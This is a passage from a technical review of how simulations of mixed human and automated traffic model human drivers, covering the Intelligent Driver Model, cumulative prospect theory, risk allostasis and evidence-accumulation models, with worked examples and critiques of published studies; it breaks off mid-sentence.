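# Prospect-theory and risk-allostasis models of human drivers in simulations of mixed human and automated traffic

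## Simulated human drivers and why their differences matter

A microscopic traffic simulation is a computer model of a road in which every vehicle moves separately. At each time step, often a tenth of a second, the program calculates a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and their difference in speed, then moves the vehicle. Macroscopic simulation, the main alternative, treats traffic as a fluid with a density and a flow, so it contains no individual drivers. Traffic engineers mostly use simulations to estimate how changes such as a new speed limit or a driver-assistance system would affect congestion. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, point out that microscopic simulation suits mixed traffic especially well because each simulated driver can have a personal set of parameters.

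Automated vehicles already share public roads with human drivers, which researchers call mixed autonomy. Developers test automated vehicles in simulations of this traffic, where they can repeat the same dangerous merge a thousand times without hurting anybody. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a survey of the available methods, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) identify the simulated surrounding traffic as the weakness. Popular simulators such as SUMO (for road networks) and CARLA (for three-dimensional scenes with cameras and sensors) move the other vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded trajectories. A recorded driver cannot react, so if the automated vehicle brakes where the original vehicle did not, the car behind stays on its recorded path, even if that means driving through the automated vehicle. A useful test therefore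 needs simulated drivers who respond to the vehicles around them.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

The usual way to get a response is a car-following model, a rule that gives a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the vehicle ahead and their speed difference. The best known is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways:

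$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\,\bigl[\,1-(v/v_0)^4-(s^*/s)^2\,\bigr], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $s$ the bumper-to-bumper gap and $\Delta v$ the closing speed, positive when the driver is catching up. On an empty road the gap term vanishes, so the driver pulls away from a standstill at the maximum acceleration $a$ and eases off near the desired speed $v_0$. In traffic, the gap term compares the gap the driver wants, $s^*$, with the actual gap $s$. The wanted gap includes the minimum gap $s_0$, which the driver keeps even at a standstill, and the distance covered in the desired time gap $T$. A time gap is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by one's own speed, in seconds. The driver wants a further allowance when closing in on a slower vehicle. This allowance is larger for a driver with a low value of comfortable braking $b$, who starts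 to slow down early. Modellers normally leave the exponent at 4, so each driver has five adjustable parameters.

Kesting and colleagues suggest values for several kinds of driver. The last row of the table shows the formula's result for three of them when the driver is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 50 m behind a vehicle travelling at 22 m/s.

| | Normal | Timid | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed (km/h) | 120 | 100 | 140 |
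| Desired time gap (s) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Minimum gap (m) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Comfortable braking (m/s²) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Resulting acceleration (m/s²) | −1.19 | −2.65 | +0.29 |

For the normal driver, the desired gap is 2 + 25 × 1.5 + 25 × 3 / (2√2.8) = 61.9 m. The speed term is (25/33.3)⁴ = 0.32 and the gap term is (61.9/50)² = 1.53, so the acceleration is 1.4 × (1 − 0.32 − 1.53) = −1.19 m/s², which is moderate braking. The timid driver brakes at more than twice the rate the normal driver finds comfortable, while the aggressive driver is still speeding up. If the vehicle in front is the automated one under test, the timid driver drops back from it and the aggressive driver closes in on it.

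The IDM has a quirk that matters to anyone who sets its parameters from measurements. Both terms count at once, so a driver who follows at close to the desired speed settles farther back than the desired time gap implies. At a steady 25 m/s the normal driver wants a gap of 39.5 m and settles at 47.8 m. A variant, IDM+, removes the discrepancy by applying only the more restrictive of the two terms:

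$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\cdot\min\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4,\; 1-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

Under IDM+ the same driver settles at exactly 39.5 m, and in the worked example brakes at 0.75 m/s² instead of 1.19. Kashifi (2025), in *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions*, adds a psychological layer to IDM+ and prefers it because it gives more realistic road capacities. (The desired-gap formula printed there has the current gap where the minimum gap belongs, a slip to correct before coding it.)

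### How drivers vary

Treiber and colleagues reproduced the types of jam they had observed by simulating identical vehicles, though they noted that closer numerical agreement would require different types of driver. Identical drivers may be a reasonable simplification for studying congestion, but they are much less suitable for testing an automated vehicle, which has to cope with each driver it meets, not just an average one.

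Recorded traffic shows clear differences between drivers. In *Challenges of Data-Driven Simulation of Diverse and Consistent Human Driving Behaviors*, Kujanpää, Baimukashev and colleagues (2024) fitted the IDM to each driver separately and to all the drivers at a site together, using NGSIM, a public set of vehicle trajectories from four American roads. Both kinds of fit were poor, but the individual fits matched recorded speeds better by a statistically significant margin. The fitted parameters also varied more from driver to driver than noise in the fitting procedure would explain.

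A test that leaves out differences between human drivers can rank automated vehicles wrongly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared their planner, which accounts for uncertainty about human drivers' intentions, with two other controllers on a simulated three-lane road. When most of the human drivers were cautious, their planner had the shortest travel time (11.4 time steps, against 12.9 and 14.6 for the others). When most were aggressive, it had the longest (20.9, against 18.2 and 19.5), though its ride was still much the smoothest.

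The mix of drivers also changes traffic as a whole, though not always in the way the style names suggest. *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which very slow IDM traffic damps out disturbances: the maximum acceleration must be at least the minimum gap divided by the square of the desired time gap. The aggressive driver in the table meets this condition (2.0 against a required 1.0), but the timid driver does not (1.0 against a required 1.23), so a very slow queue of timid drivers would turn small disturbances into stop-and-go waves.

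Within-driver variation is change in one driver's behaviour over time. For example, drivers tend to leave longer gaps after a spell in congestion. Kesting and colleagues model this by letting the desired time gap drift towards 1.8 times its normal value while the driver is stuck, with a time constant of about five minutes. A driver who starts at 1.5 s would want about 2.3 s after five minutes at a standstill. Shorter-lived fluctuations also matter. In experiments with platoons of 25 and 51 cars, which Zhou and colleagues review, speed fluctuations grew quickly over the first few cars and then more slowly towards the back. The IDM with constant parameters produces the opposite pattern, and versions with random variation in each driver's behaviour match the experiments much better. An automated vehicle some way back in a simulated platoon of unvarying drivers therefore meets disturbances of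 the wrong size. Those drivers may also be unrealistically easy for it to predict, because their style never changes.

A simulation can also include too much of this variation. Kujanpää and colleagues split long trajectories in half and fitted the IDM to each half. The two halves of one driver's trajectory gave more similar parameters than trajectories from two different drivers did. This pattern disappeared in short trajectories, probably because noise in the fitting swamped it. A simulation that redraws a driver's parameters every few seconds therefore misses the fact that a driver who tailgates at the start of a journey is usually still tailgating at the end.

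Drivers who want the same gap may still differ in how accurately they judge it, and a driver may misjudge it only while looking at a phone. Drivers in the basic IDM know the gap and the closing speed exactly and respond at once, and the braking term keeps them from colliding as long as the vehicle can physically brake hard enough. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this makes the model, like any collision-free model, unsuitable for evaluating safety. Kesting and colleagues had made a related point in 2008. Collisions do sometimes occur in such simulations, from numerical instability or for kinematic reasons, but they can't be used to explain or predict real ones. The absence of collisions in a simulation with IDM drivers is therefore weak evidence that an automated vehicle is safe, since none of those drivers will ever look up too late and hit it from behind. Modellers can add perception errors.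 Kashifi describes a 2010 model by Yang and Peng in which drivers judge distance less accurately the farther away the vehicle ahead is.

### Style categories and latent variables

Most simulations that include differences between drivers represent them with fixed categories. The modeller defines a few styles, gives each a set of parameter values and assigns drivers to styles in chosen proportions. Cheng and colleagues use a balanced mix of 20% aggressive, 60% normal and 20% cautious IDM drivers, along with mixes in which 60% are aggressive or 60% are cautious.

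The method is easy to reproduce, but the style labels can overstate how much the drivers differ. Cheng and colleagues' three styles, from aggressive to cautious, differ in only two settings: the minimum gap (1.6 m, 2.0 m or 2.6 m) and an imperfection parameter that makes driving more or less random (0.8, 0.5 or 0.25). With a desired time gap of 1.5 s, the difference in minimum gap changes the desired gap at 25 m/s from 39.1 m for an aggressive driver to 40.1 m for a cautious one, which few drivers would notice. Most of the difference between the styles must come from the randomness. Their aggressive driver is mainly an erratic one, and the mix includes no driver who follows closely but precisely, or who is cautious but clumsy. Even these modest differences coincided with a reversal in the ranking of the planners, which suggests that larger differences are worth testing.

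Kesting and colleagues make the categories less rigid by randomly varying each driver's values around those of the class, for instance by up to 20%. Kujanpää and colleagues advise against drawing values from a normal distribution, because the distributions of individually fitted parameters in their data often had several peaks or long tails. A normal distribution would therefore give too many middling drivers and too few extreme ones. They acknowledge that part of the shape they found may come from the poor fit of the IDM and from errors in the NGSIM recordings.

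Driver models can also be learned from data. A neural network trained on recorded driving takes as input the traffic situation and a few numbers that represent the individual driver. These numbers are latent variables, meaning that nobody measures them and the network learns how to use them during training. The simulation creates a new driver by drawing new numbers. This can capture combinations of habits that no modeller thought to specify. However, the numbers aren't labelled with traits, so an engineer can't directly specify a driver with slow reactions and a taste for risk.

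### The case for psychological parameters

Rahmani and colleagues argue that simulations should vary psychologically meaningful quantities, such as reaction time, risk tolerance and attentional capacity, instead of relying on what they call "arbitrary latent variable sampling". An engineer could then specify a distracted driver with a high tolerance for risk and know what the specification meant. They add that models trained only on recorded trajectories cannot predict the inattention and misjudgement behind most crashes. Such models also lack a basis for predicting how people will behave around automated vehicles, since older recordings contain no such encounters.

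The point about errors is sound for the data now available, because recordings of near-misses are scarce, though a learned model trained on enough of them might do better than the survey suggests. The point about new situations assumes that a person's risk tolerance, measured in ordinary traffic, stays the same when following an automated vehicle. That assumption needs its own evidence, because the survey itself describes drivers who adjust their following distance as their trust in such vehicles changes.

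Two of the theories that Rahmani and colleagues review deal directly with risk. The first, cumulative prospect theory, comes from the psychology of decisions and holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give losses more weight than gains of the same size, and typically overweight small probabilities. A driver would then give a slight chance of a crash a lot of weight when comparing it with the certainty of arriving later. Drivers can differ in how strong each of these tendencies is.

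According to the psychologist Ray Fuller's risk allostasis theory, drivers adjust their speed and distance to keep the risk they feel within a preferred range, rather than adding up gains and losses. A driver who takes a phone call drops back, and the same driver speeds up on an empty straight road. The preferred range, or target risk, differs from person to person.

In their survey, Rahmani and colleagues say that prospect-theory parameters are difficult to calibrate so that simulated trajectories match recorded ones. They also say the theory covers only single decisions, not how choices unfold over time. That is too strong, since Kashifi cites a 2015 car-following model by Hamdar and colleagues that uses prospect theory to represent how drivers choose their accelerations. Rahmani and colleagues note that the target risk in risk-allostasis models cannot be observed directly and is hard to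 estimate. They add that these models cover only speed and following distance and do not explain strategic interaction, such as when two drivers each wait to see whether the other will yield.

The theories are all hard to calibrate, which matters in deciding whether to use them. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that most estimates of psychological parameters come from small laboratory experiments, and that methods for estimating them from large sets of ordinary driving data have yet to be developed. Even the IDM's five parameters, which all have a plain physical meaning, are hard to estimate from trajectories. When Kujanpää and colleagues fitted the model twice to the same trajectory, they got noticeably different values.

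## Modelling a single driving decision with cumulative prospect theory

A driver waiting to turn across oncoming traffic chooses between a small, certain delay and a gamble. Going now will probably save time, but it may end in a collision. In expected utility theory, the traditional model of such choices, a person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total. Cumulative prospect theory also multiplies and adds, but it replaces utilities with gains and losses, and probabilities with decision weights. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) developed it in *Advances in Prospect Theory* to account for the ways people break the rules of expected utility when they choose between gambles.

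### Gains, losses and decision weights

The calculation starts from a reference point, the outcome from which a person counts gains and losses. If the driver's reference point is waiting, then getting through 12 s sooner is a gain of 12 s. A value function then converts each gain or loss $x$ into a subjective value:

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

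The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are normally below 1, so each additional second matters slightly less than the last. The multiplier $\lambda$ represents loss aversion, and a value above 1 gives a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates (0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for $\lambda$), a gain of 12 s has a value of 8.9 and a loss of 12 s has a value of −20.0.

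Probabilities pass through a weighting function, with one exponent for gains ($\gamma$, median 0.61) and another for losses ($\delta$, median 0.69):

$$w^{+}(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}},\qquad w^{-}(p)=\frac{p^{\delta}}{\left(p^{\delta}+(1-p)^{\delta}\right)^{1/\delta}}$$

An exponent of 1 would leave probabilities as they are. The median exponents raise small probabilities and lower large ones:

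| Probability | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for a gain | 0.055 | 0.186 | 0.421 | 0.712 | 0.912 |
| Weight for a loss | 0.040 | 0.170 | 0.454 | 0.775 | 0.945 |

When an option has only one possible gain and one possible loss, these weights go straight into the sum. With more outcomes, the word "cumulative" in the theory's name starts to matter. The modeller ranks the losses from the worst upwards and applies the weighting function to running totals of probability. The decision weight of each loss is the amount by which it raises the weighted total. Gains work the same way, starting from the best. If the outcomes are $x_{-m}$ (the worst loss) to $x_n$ (the best gain), the weights and the overall value of an option are:

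$$\pi_i^{-}=w^{-}(p_{-m}+\dots+p_i)-w^{-}(p_{-m}+\dots+p_{i-1})$$

$$\pi_i^{+}=w^{+}(p_i+\dots+p_n)-w^{+}(p_{i+1}+\dots+p_n)$$

$$V=\sum_i \pi_i\,v(x_i)$$

Suppose that going carries a 1% chance of losing 400 s and a 9% chance of losing 20 s. Cumulative prospect theory gives the larger loss a weight of $w^{-}(0.01)=0.040$ and the smaller one a weight of $w^{-}(0.10)-w^{-}(0.01)=0.130$. The original prospect theory of 1979 transformed each probability separately, which can predict a preference for a clearly worse option when there are many outcomes. Ten possible losses of just under 20 s, each with a 1% chance, would have a total weight of 0.40. A single 10% chance of losing the full 20 s would have a weight of only 0.17, so the theory predicts that the driver would prefer it even though it is worse. Under the cumulative rule, the total weight is 0.17 in both cases. A modeller can therefore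 divide collisions into several grades of severity without inflating the total weight of crashing.

The median parameters come from 25 graduate students, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. They received a flat fee that did not depend on their answers. Twenty-two showed the full pattern the theory implies, avoiding risk with likely gains and unlikely losses and seeking it with unlikely gains and likely losses. But the amounts a student accepted in place of likely gains hardly predicted the amounts the same student accepted in place of unlikely losses. The average correlation was 0.05, compared with about 0.4 between answers of the same type. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that there is no general trait of risk aversion. Going at a junction combines a likely gain with an unlikely loss, so these data give little support to a simulation that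 assigns each driver one overall "risk tolerance".

The weighting formula is also least reliable for the very small probabilities that matter most in driving. It fits well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, but Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. Their table shows both tendencies. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing \$200 as equivalent to a sure loss of \$3, and a 1% chance of losing \$400 as equivalent to a sure loss of \$14. The formula with the median parameters gives \$5 and \$10. Real crash probabilities are far smaller than 1%, so applying the formula to them means extrapolating well beyond the data.

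### A worked decision at a junction

Suppose that going saves 12 s with probability 0.99 and leads, with probability 0.01, to a conflict that the driver would accept a 400 s delay to avoid. Waiting is the reference point, so its value is zero and the driver goes if going has a positive value. The expected value of going is 0.99 × 12 − 0.01 × 400 = +7.9 s, so a driver who maximises expected value would go.

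With the median parameters, the gain of 12 s has a value of 8.91 and a decision weight of 0.912. The loss of 400 s has a value of −2.25 × 194.9 = −438.5 and a decision weight of 0.0397. The total is 8.12 − 17.40 = −9.3, so the driver waits.

The next table compares versions of the model that include or leave out different parts of the theory. The middle column uses seconds unchanged, and the last column applies the exponent of 0.88 to them.

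| Parts in use | Value of going, linear seconds | Value of going, exponent 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | +7.9 | +6.9 |
| Loss aversion only | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Probability weighting only | −4.9 | +0.4 |
| Both | −24.8 | −9.3 |

With the exponent in place, the driver waits only if the model includes both loss aversion and probability weighting. The exponent shrinks the large loss proportionally more than the small gain, and without it probability weighting alone would make the driver wait. A modeller who drops the exponent to save a parameter, because 0.88 is nearly 1, can therefore reverse the predicted decision.

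The models also differ in how likely a conflict must be before the driver waits. A driver who maximises expected value goes if the probability of a conflict is below 2.9%. Under cumulative prospect theory with the median parameters, this threshold falls to about 0.34%.

The example also shows that drivers with different parameter values can behave the same way. At a 1% risk, this driver waits if loss aversion is above about 1.05. Drivers with loss aversions of 1.5, 2.25 and 3 would therefore all wait at this junction, and would behave differently only at safer ones.

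### Merging at a roundabout

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, applied cumulative prospect theory to recorded driving to predict whether a driver entering a roundabout would pull out in front of a car already on it or let that car go first. The recordings came from a public dataset that some of the same researchers had helped to build. Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *INTERACTION Dataset*, describe filming busy merges, junctions and roundabouts from drones and traffic cameras, with drone footage from the United States, China, Germany and Bulgaria. They chose crowded sites at rush hour, where drivers regularly contest the right of way. In one sequence, a driver entering a roundabout forces a car with priority to stop.

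In the model, yielding has a certain outcome. Passing is a gamble on the other driver: if that driver yields, the merge succeeds, and if not, the merging driver has to brake and give up. Sun and colleagues estimated the unknown quantities in three steps:

1. They learned what drivers want from stretches of driving in which no decision about passing was needed. The method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the preferences under which the recorded trajectories would be the most likely ones. The preferences covered keeping to the speed of traffic, low acceleration, low jerk (smooth changes in acceleration) and distance from the other car.
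2. They calculated the best trajectory, and its utility, for each of the three situations: passing when the other driver yields, passing when the other driver does not, and yielding. They estimated the probability that the other driver would yield from the difference between the two cars' times to reach the crossing point.
3. They fitted the value exponent and the weighting exponent to the drivers' actual decisions. A logistic curve turned the difference in value between passing and yielding into a probability of passing.

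Sun and colleagues divided their data, which covered 67 encounters, into 2,680 one-second frames. The prospect-theory model predicted 95.45% of decisions correctly, compared with 81.82% for a simple rule under which the car that would reach the crossing point first is more likely to go first. The model takes its probability of yielding from the same formula as the rule, so the improvement comes from the learned preferences and the treatment of value and probability that the model adds.

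However, the effects of those two additions can't be separated. Sun and colleagues did not test the same learned preferences with ordinary expected utility, so the preferences alone might account for most of the gain. The fitted value exponent was 0.98, almost linear. The fitted weighting exponent was 0.67, close to the students' 0.61, so a 90% chance of the other driver yielding counts as about 76%. The model includes no loss aversion, because it sets the reference point at a utility of zero and treats every outcome as a gain, even a failed merge that ends in hard braking. The comparison may also rest on only a few dozen decisions. Both percentages are exact fractions of 22 (21 and 18 correct), and neither is a possible fraction of the 536 frames that a 20% test set would contain.

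Anyone who codes the model should correct two slips. The printed formula for the value of passing appears to swap the decision weights, so passing would become more attractive as the other driver became less likely to yield. The text also describes the curvature of the value function backwards, although the accompanying formula is right.

Sun and colleagues also trained a small neural network, with a memory layer of 16 units and two further layers of eight. It predicted 97% of decisions when they divided the frames at random between training and testing. Each encounter supplied an average of about 40 frames, so nearly every test frame had close neighbours in the training set. When they kept all the frames from each encounter in the same set, accuracy fell to 65%. They took this as evidence that prospect theory needs less data, which was a fair conclusion for 67 encounters in 2019. Learned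 driver models now train on far larger datasets. Rahmani and colleagues list the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public contest for simulated road users, among the main benchmarks. The 2019 result does not show how prospect theory would compare with models trained on this much data.

Later studies have used stronger baseline models for comparison, though mostly to test other psychological theories. Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic*, adapted Commotions, a model in which drivers perceive each other imperfectly, reason about what the other wants and build up evidence before acting. They compared it with established prediction models trained on data, using left turns, roundabout entries and crossings. Besides random test sets, they used a deliberately hard one made up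 of the smallest gaps that drivers had accepted and the largest they had refused. Commotions matched or beat the trained models on several of the datasets. A model with psychological assumptions can therefore compete on prediction, but this result is not evidence for prospect theory in particular, which Commotions does not use.

*General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) extended the comparison to two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, by having them control a car in a simplified merge. Like human drivers, both were more likely to merge first the larger their projected lead at the merge point. This effect was as strong for o3 as for humans (a coefficient of 1.11) and less than half as strong for Gemini (0.50). Neither model reproduced the human response to differences in speed. Both are now some generations old, so newer models may do better.

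### Stopping at a yellow light

Researchers cannot tell from recorded traffic what probabilities the drivers had in mind. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by describing a drive to people and, in most conditions, telling them the odds. Thirty American participants on an online platform imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a \$500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a different fine.

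Kwon and colleagues varied three things:

- The light turned red 5% of the time or 95% of the time.
- Participants learned the probability as a number, learned it from a record of earlier drivers (19 of 380 had met a red light), or did not learn it at all.
- They had eight seconds to answer or as long as they liked.

Most participants chose to stop in every condition, even though stopping had the smaller expected loss when the chance of red was 95% and the larger one when it was 5%. They were evidently paying attention, because in separate questions where one option was much better, they picked it 93% of the time.

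Kwon and colleagues then fitted two models to the proportions who stopped and accelerated. In the noisily rational model, people usually choose the option with the higher expected reward but sometimes make mistakes:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\theta R(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\theta R(a')}}$$

Here $R(a)$ is the expected reward of action $a$, and $\theta$ is a rationality coefficient. The driver chooses at random when $\theta$ is zero and almost always chooses the best action when it is large. The risk-aware model uses the same formula but replaces the expected reward with the value from cumulative prospect theory. It also rescales the decision weights to sum to 1, which Tversky and Kahneman do not. In the junction example, this rescaling would lower the value of the "go" action from −9.3 to −9.8.

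The risk-aware model was closer to the participants' choices overall, but its whole advantage came from the 5% conditions. In the 95% conditions, the models did not differ significantly. The advantage arose because the noisily rational formula can never give the worse option more than half of the choices. When most participants picked that option, the noisily rational model could do no better than predict an even split.

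Prospect theory offers a plausible explanation of the majority's choice. A driver with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters would pay up to about \$41 to avoid a 5% chance of a \$500 fine, which costs \$25 on average. If the fine for arriving late were between those two amounts, such a driver would stop even though accelerating was cheaper on average. But a plain dislike of running red lights would lead to the same choice. The calculation of rewards includes only the fines, and a participant may also have imagined a crash or thought it wrong to speed up. A noisily rational model with a larger penalty for running the light would also predict stopping, without any distortion of probabilities.

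There are other reasons to be cautious about the size of the advantage. The risk-aware model has five more parameters than the model it was compared with, and the fitted curves differed between conditions, with drivers averse to risk when red was rare and neutral when it was common. A stricter test would use one set of parameters for both. In a follow-up with invented choices, the risk-aware model also fitted drivers who recklessly accelerated at a light that nearly always turned red. Kwon and colleagues present this as a strength, and it is one for a robot that has to anticipate all kinds of people. But it is weak evidence for the theory, because a model that can fit both excessive caution and excessive boldness would have fitted almost any result. They also warn that the model could overfit when data are scarce.

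Neither of the two driving studies tests loss aversion, the best-known part of the theory. In Sun and colleagues' study, all outcomes are gains. In the traffic-light study, both options carry a fine, so every outcome is a loss. Loss aversion then multiplies the values of both options by the same factor and cannot change which is better.

Models of noisy choice can also cover two drivers who react to each other. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) uses a quantal response equilibrium, in which each driver tends to choose the better action, makes some mistakes and allows for the other's mistakes. Unlike the roundabout model, it doesn't need an outside estimate of whether the other driver will yield. The paper reports a 1.5% gain in efficiency over two simpler models when vehicles interact. This gain measures how smoothly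 the simulated traffic moves, and is little evidence of whether real drivers reason in this way.

### The choice of reference point

The junction example took waiting as the reference point. If the driver instead already feels entitled to be through the junction, perhaps after a long wait, then waiting is a loss of 12 s, with a value of −20.0. Going has a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of losing 412 s (the 400 s plus the 12 s that the driver had already counted on), which gives a value of 0.0397 × −450.1 = −17.9. Going is now the better option, so the decision has reversed even though the road, the risk and the driver's parameters are unchanged.

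Critics can fairly object that the theory explains too much, because if a simulated driver waits when a real one went, the modeller can shift the reference point until the two agree. Tversky and Kahneman divide a choice into a framing phase, in which the person settles what counts as a gain or a loss, and a valuation phase, to which their formulas apply. They acknowledge that no formal theory of framing is available.

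The freedom to choose the reference point also makes the other parameters harder to interpret. With "already through" as the reference point, the driver in the example goes as long as the risk of a conflict is below about 1.2%. A driver who takes waiting as the reference point and has a loss aversion of 0.93 would switch at the same risk. An observer at this junction could not distinguish the first driver, who is impatient and has ordinary loss aversion, from the second, who gives losses slightly less weight than gains.

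The objection is much weaker if the modeller has to state a rule for the reference point before looking at the decisions. For example, the rule could be that drivers start with waiting as their reference point and move towards "already through" the longer they wait. The same driver should then accept riskier gaps after a long wait than after a short one, which observations could disprove. This could be tested at the busiest sites Zhan and colleagues describe, where drivers sometimes wait for minutes with a queue honking behind them. Impatience could produce the same pattern without any change of reference point, if drivers come to value each second more highly as they wait. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to vary both the possible time saving and the length of the wait. Sun and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues each used only one fixed reference point, so their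 results cannot show whether it shifts during a wait.

### The timing of the decision

Prospect theory compares options at one moment, but a driver at a junction watches the gap change and has to choose when to act. Ignoring this can badly distort a simulation. For example, if a simulated driver chooses by the noisily rational formula with prospect-theory values, a rationality coefficient of 0.1 and a value of −9.3 for going give a 28% probability of going. If the program repeats the choice every tenth of a second, the probability that the driver is still waiting after one second is 0.72^10, or less than 4%. A driver who would probably wait if choosing once therefore almost always goes within a second, and halving the time step would make the driver go even sooner. Letting each driver decide once per gap avoids this error but leaves open when during the gap the driver should decide. Car-following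 is harder to model because the driver adjusts acceleration continuously.

The studies described so far do not fill this gap. The roundabout model gives a separate prediction for each one-second frame and has no point at which the driver commits to a decision. Kwon and colleagues limited the time available in some conditions but modelled only what people chose. They note that their human experiments involved single-step choices and that their only longer action sequences came from a simple grid world.

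The main alternative makes timing part of the decision. In an evidence accumulation model, a driver gathers noisy evidence for and against going and acts when the total reaches a boundary. *Are you sure?* (2024) models left turns across oncoming traffic in this way. The evidence $x$ for going changes from moment to moment as

$$dx = r\,[g(t)-g_c]\,dt + dW$$

where $g(t)$ is the size of the gap, combining the oncoming car's distance with its time to arrival, $g_c$ is a critical gap and $r$ sets how quickly evidence builds up. The last term, $dW$, is random noise. A large gap pushes the total towards the boundary for going, and a gap below the critical size pushes it towards waiting. The boundaries close in as the gap shrinks, so the driver needs less evidence as time runs out. The model therefore predicts both the choice and how long the driver takes to make it.

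*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply accumulation models to tasks such as turning, overtaking, braking and crossing the road. Seven of these compared accumulation models with fixed-threshold models, in which a road user responds as soon as some cue becomes strong enough. Accumulation models performed better in five, partially better in one and worse in one. This evidence is not fully independent, because 23 of the 28 publications share at least one author with the review. Accumulation models also had no consistent advantage over other methods. A statistical regression predicted brake timing better in one case, and a neural network reproduced pedestrians' crossing decisions about as well in another.

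Zgonnikov and colleagues (2024) found that a model with fixed boundaries could reproduce which left-turn gaps drivers accepted. To reproduce how long drivers took to decide, the model also needed evidence that changed with the gap and boundaries that narrowed. A model that predicts choices correctly can therefore still get their timing wrong, which is the risk with prospect theory. At yellow lights, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the evidence shifted from favouring going to favouring stopping as the time needed to reach the stop line increased. Their fitted model also predicted behaviour in a condition they had not used to fit it. Those drivers were responding to a changing physical situation, which the written question about a \$500 ticket leaves out.

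Merging adds a difficulty because each driver's timing is also a signal to the other. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023) combines perceived risk with communication between drivers, without assuming that either driver is rational. The model accurately described who merged first, the safety margins and the drivers' changes of speed in a simplified merge. A single comparison of two prospects can predict only who merges first.

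The timing objection therefore holds for the theory as Tversky and Kahneman wrote it, but the theory could still be part of a larger model. The difference in prospect value between going and waiting could set the rate at which evidence builds up, so a loss-averse driver would hesitate longer as well as refusing more gaps. Bontje and colleagues describe a related result for pedestrians. Ma and colleagues (2025) compared a model driven by the expected usefulness of crossing with one driven by the approaching car's time to arrival. The first model fitted recordings of brain activity better.

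The combined model would be hard to estimate. It adds a rate, a boundary and usually a delay for perception and movement to the five parameters of prospect theory. Bontje and colleagues report that the accumulation parameters already compensate for one another during fitting. Half of the publications they reviewed fitted a single set of parameters to all participants together, which can describe the typical timing of a left turn but not how much timing varies between drivers.

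## Turning prospect theory into a car-following rule

A driver in traffic adjusts speed continuously. *Modeling Driver Behavior as a Sequential Risk Taking Task* (Hamdar, Treiber, Mahmassani and Kesting, 2008) proposed a car-following model in which the driver compares possible accelerations at each moment. Each is a small gamble, because accelerating harder gains speed but raises the chance of hitting the vehicle ahead. Hamdar, Mahmassani and Treiber developed the model further in *From behavioral psychology to acceleration modeling* (2015), and their December 2013 preprint sets out the equations.

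Unlike the IDM, this model has no braking rule that prevents collisions. Its drivers avoid crashes only because they weigh a possible crash heavily, so their own choices can cause a collision.

### The utility of an acceleration

The driver gives each possible acceleration $a$ a utility with two parts:

$$U(a)=U_{PT}(a)-w_c\,p_c(a)$$

The first part, the value of gaining or losing speed, comes from prospect theory. The second is the estimated probability of a crash, $p_c$, multiplied by the crash weight, $w_c$. (The preprint omits the minus sign from the second part but gives it a negative slope, which is correct.) In principle, a crash at high speed should count for more than a bump in a queue. Hamdar and colleagues allow for this in the general form of the model, then treat all crashes as equally serious to keep the model simple.

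Several Greek letters now change their meaning. These are the starting values for the simulations:

| Parameter | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Value exponent | $\gamma$ | 0.3 |
| Loss aversion | $w_m$ | 4 |
| Crash weight | $w_c$ | 100,000 |
| Uncertainty about the leader's speed | $\alpha$ | 0.08 |
| Time horizon | $\tau$ | 5 s |
| Rationality coefficient | $\beta$ | 5 |
| Correlation time | $\tau_{corr}$ | 20 s |
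| Maximum acceleration | $a_{max}$ | 1.5 m/s² |
| Desired speed | $v_0$ | 30 m/s |
| Minimum gap | $s_0$ | 3 m |
| Acceleration scale | $a_0$ | 1 m/s² |

Calibration adjusts the first seven and leaves the last four fixed. The value of a change in speed is

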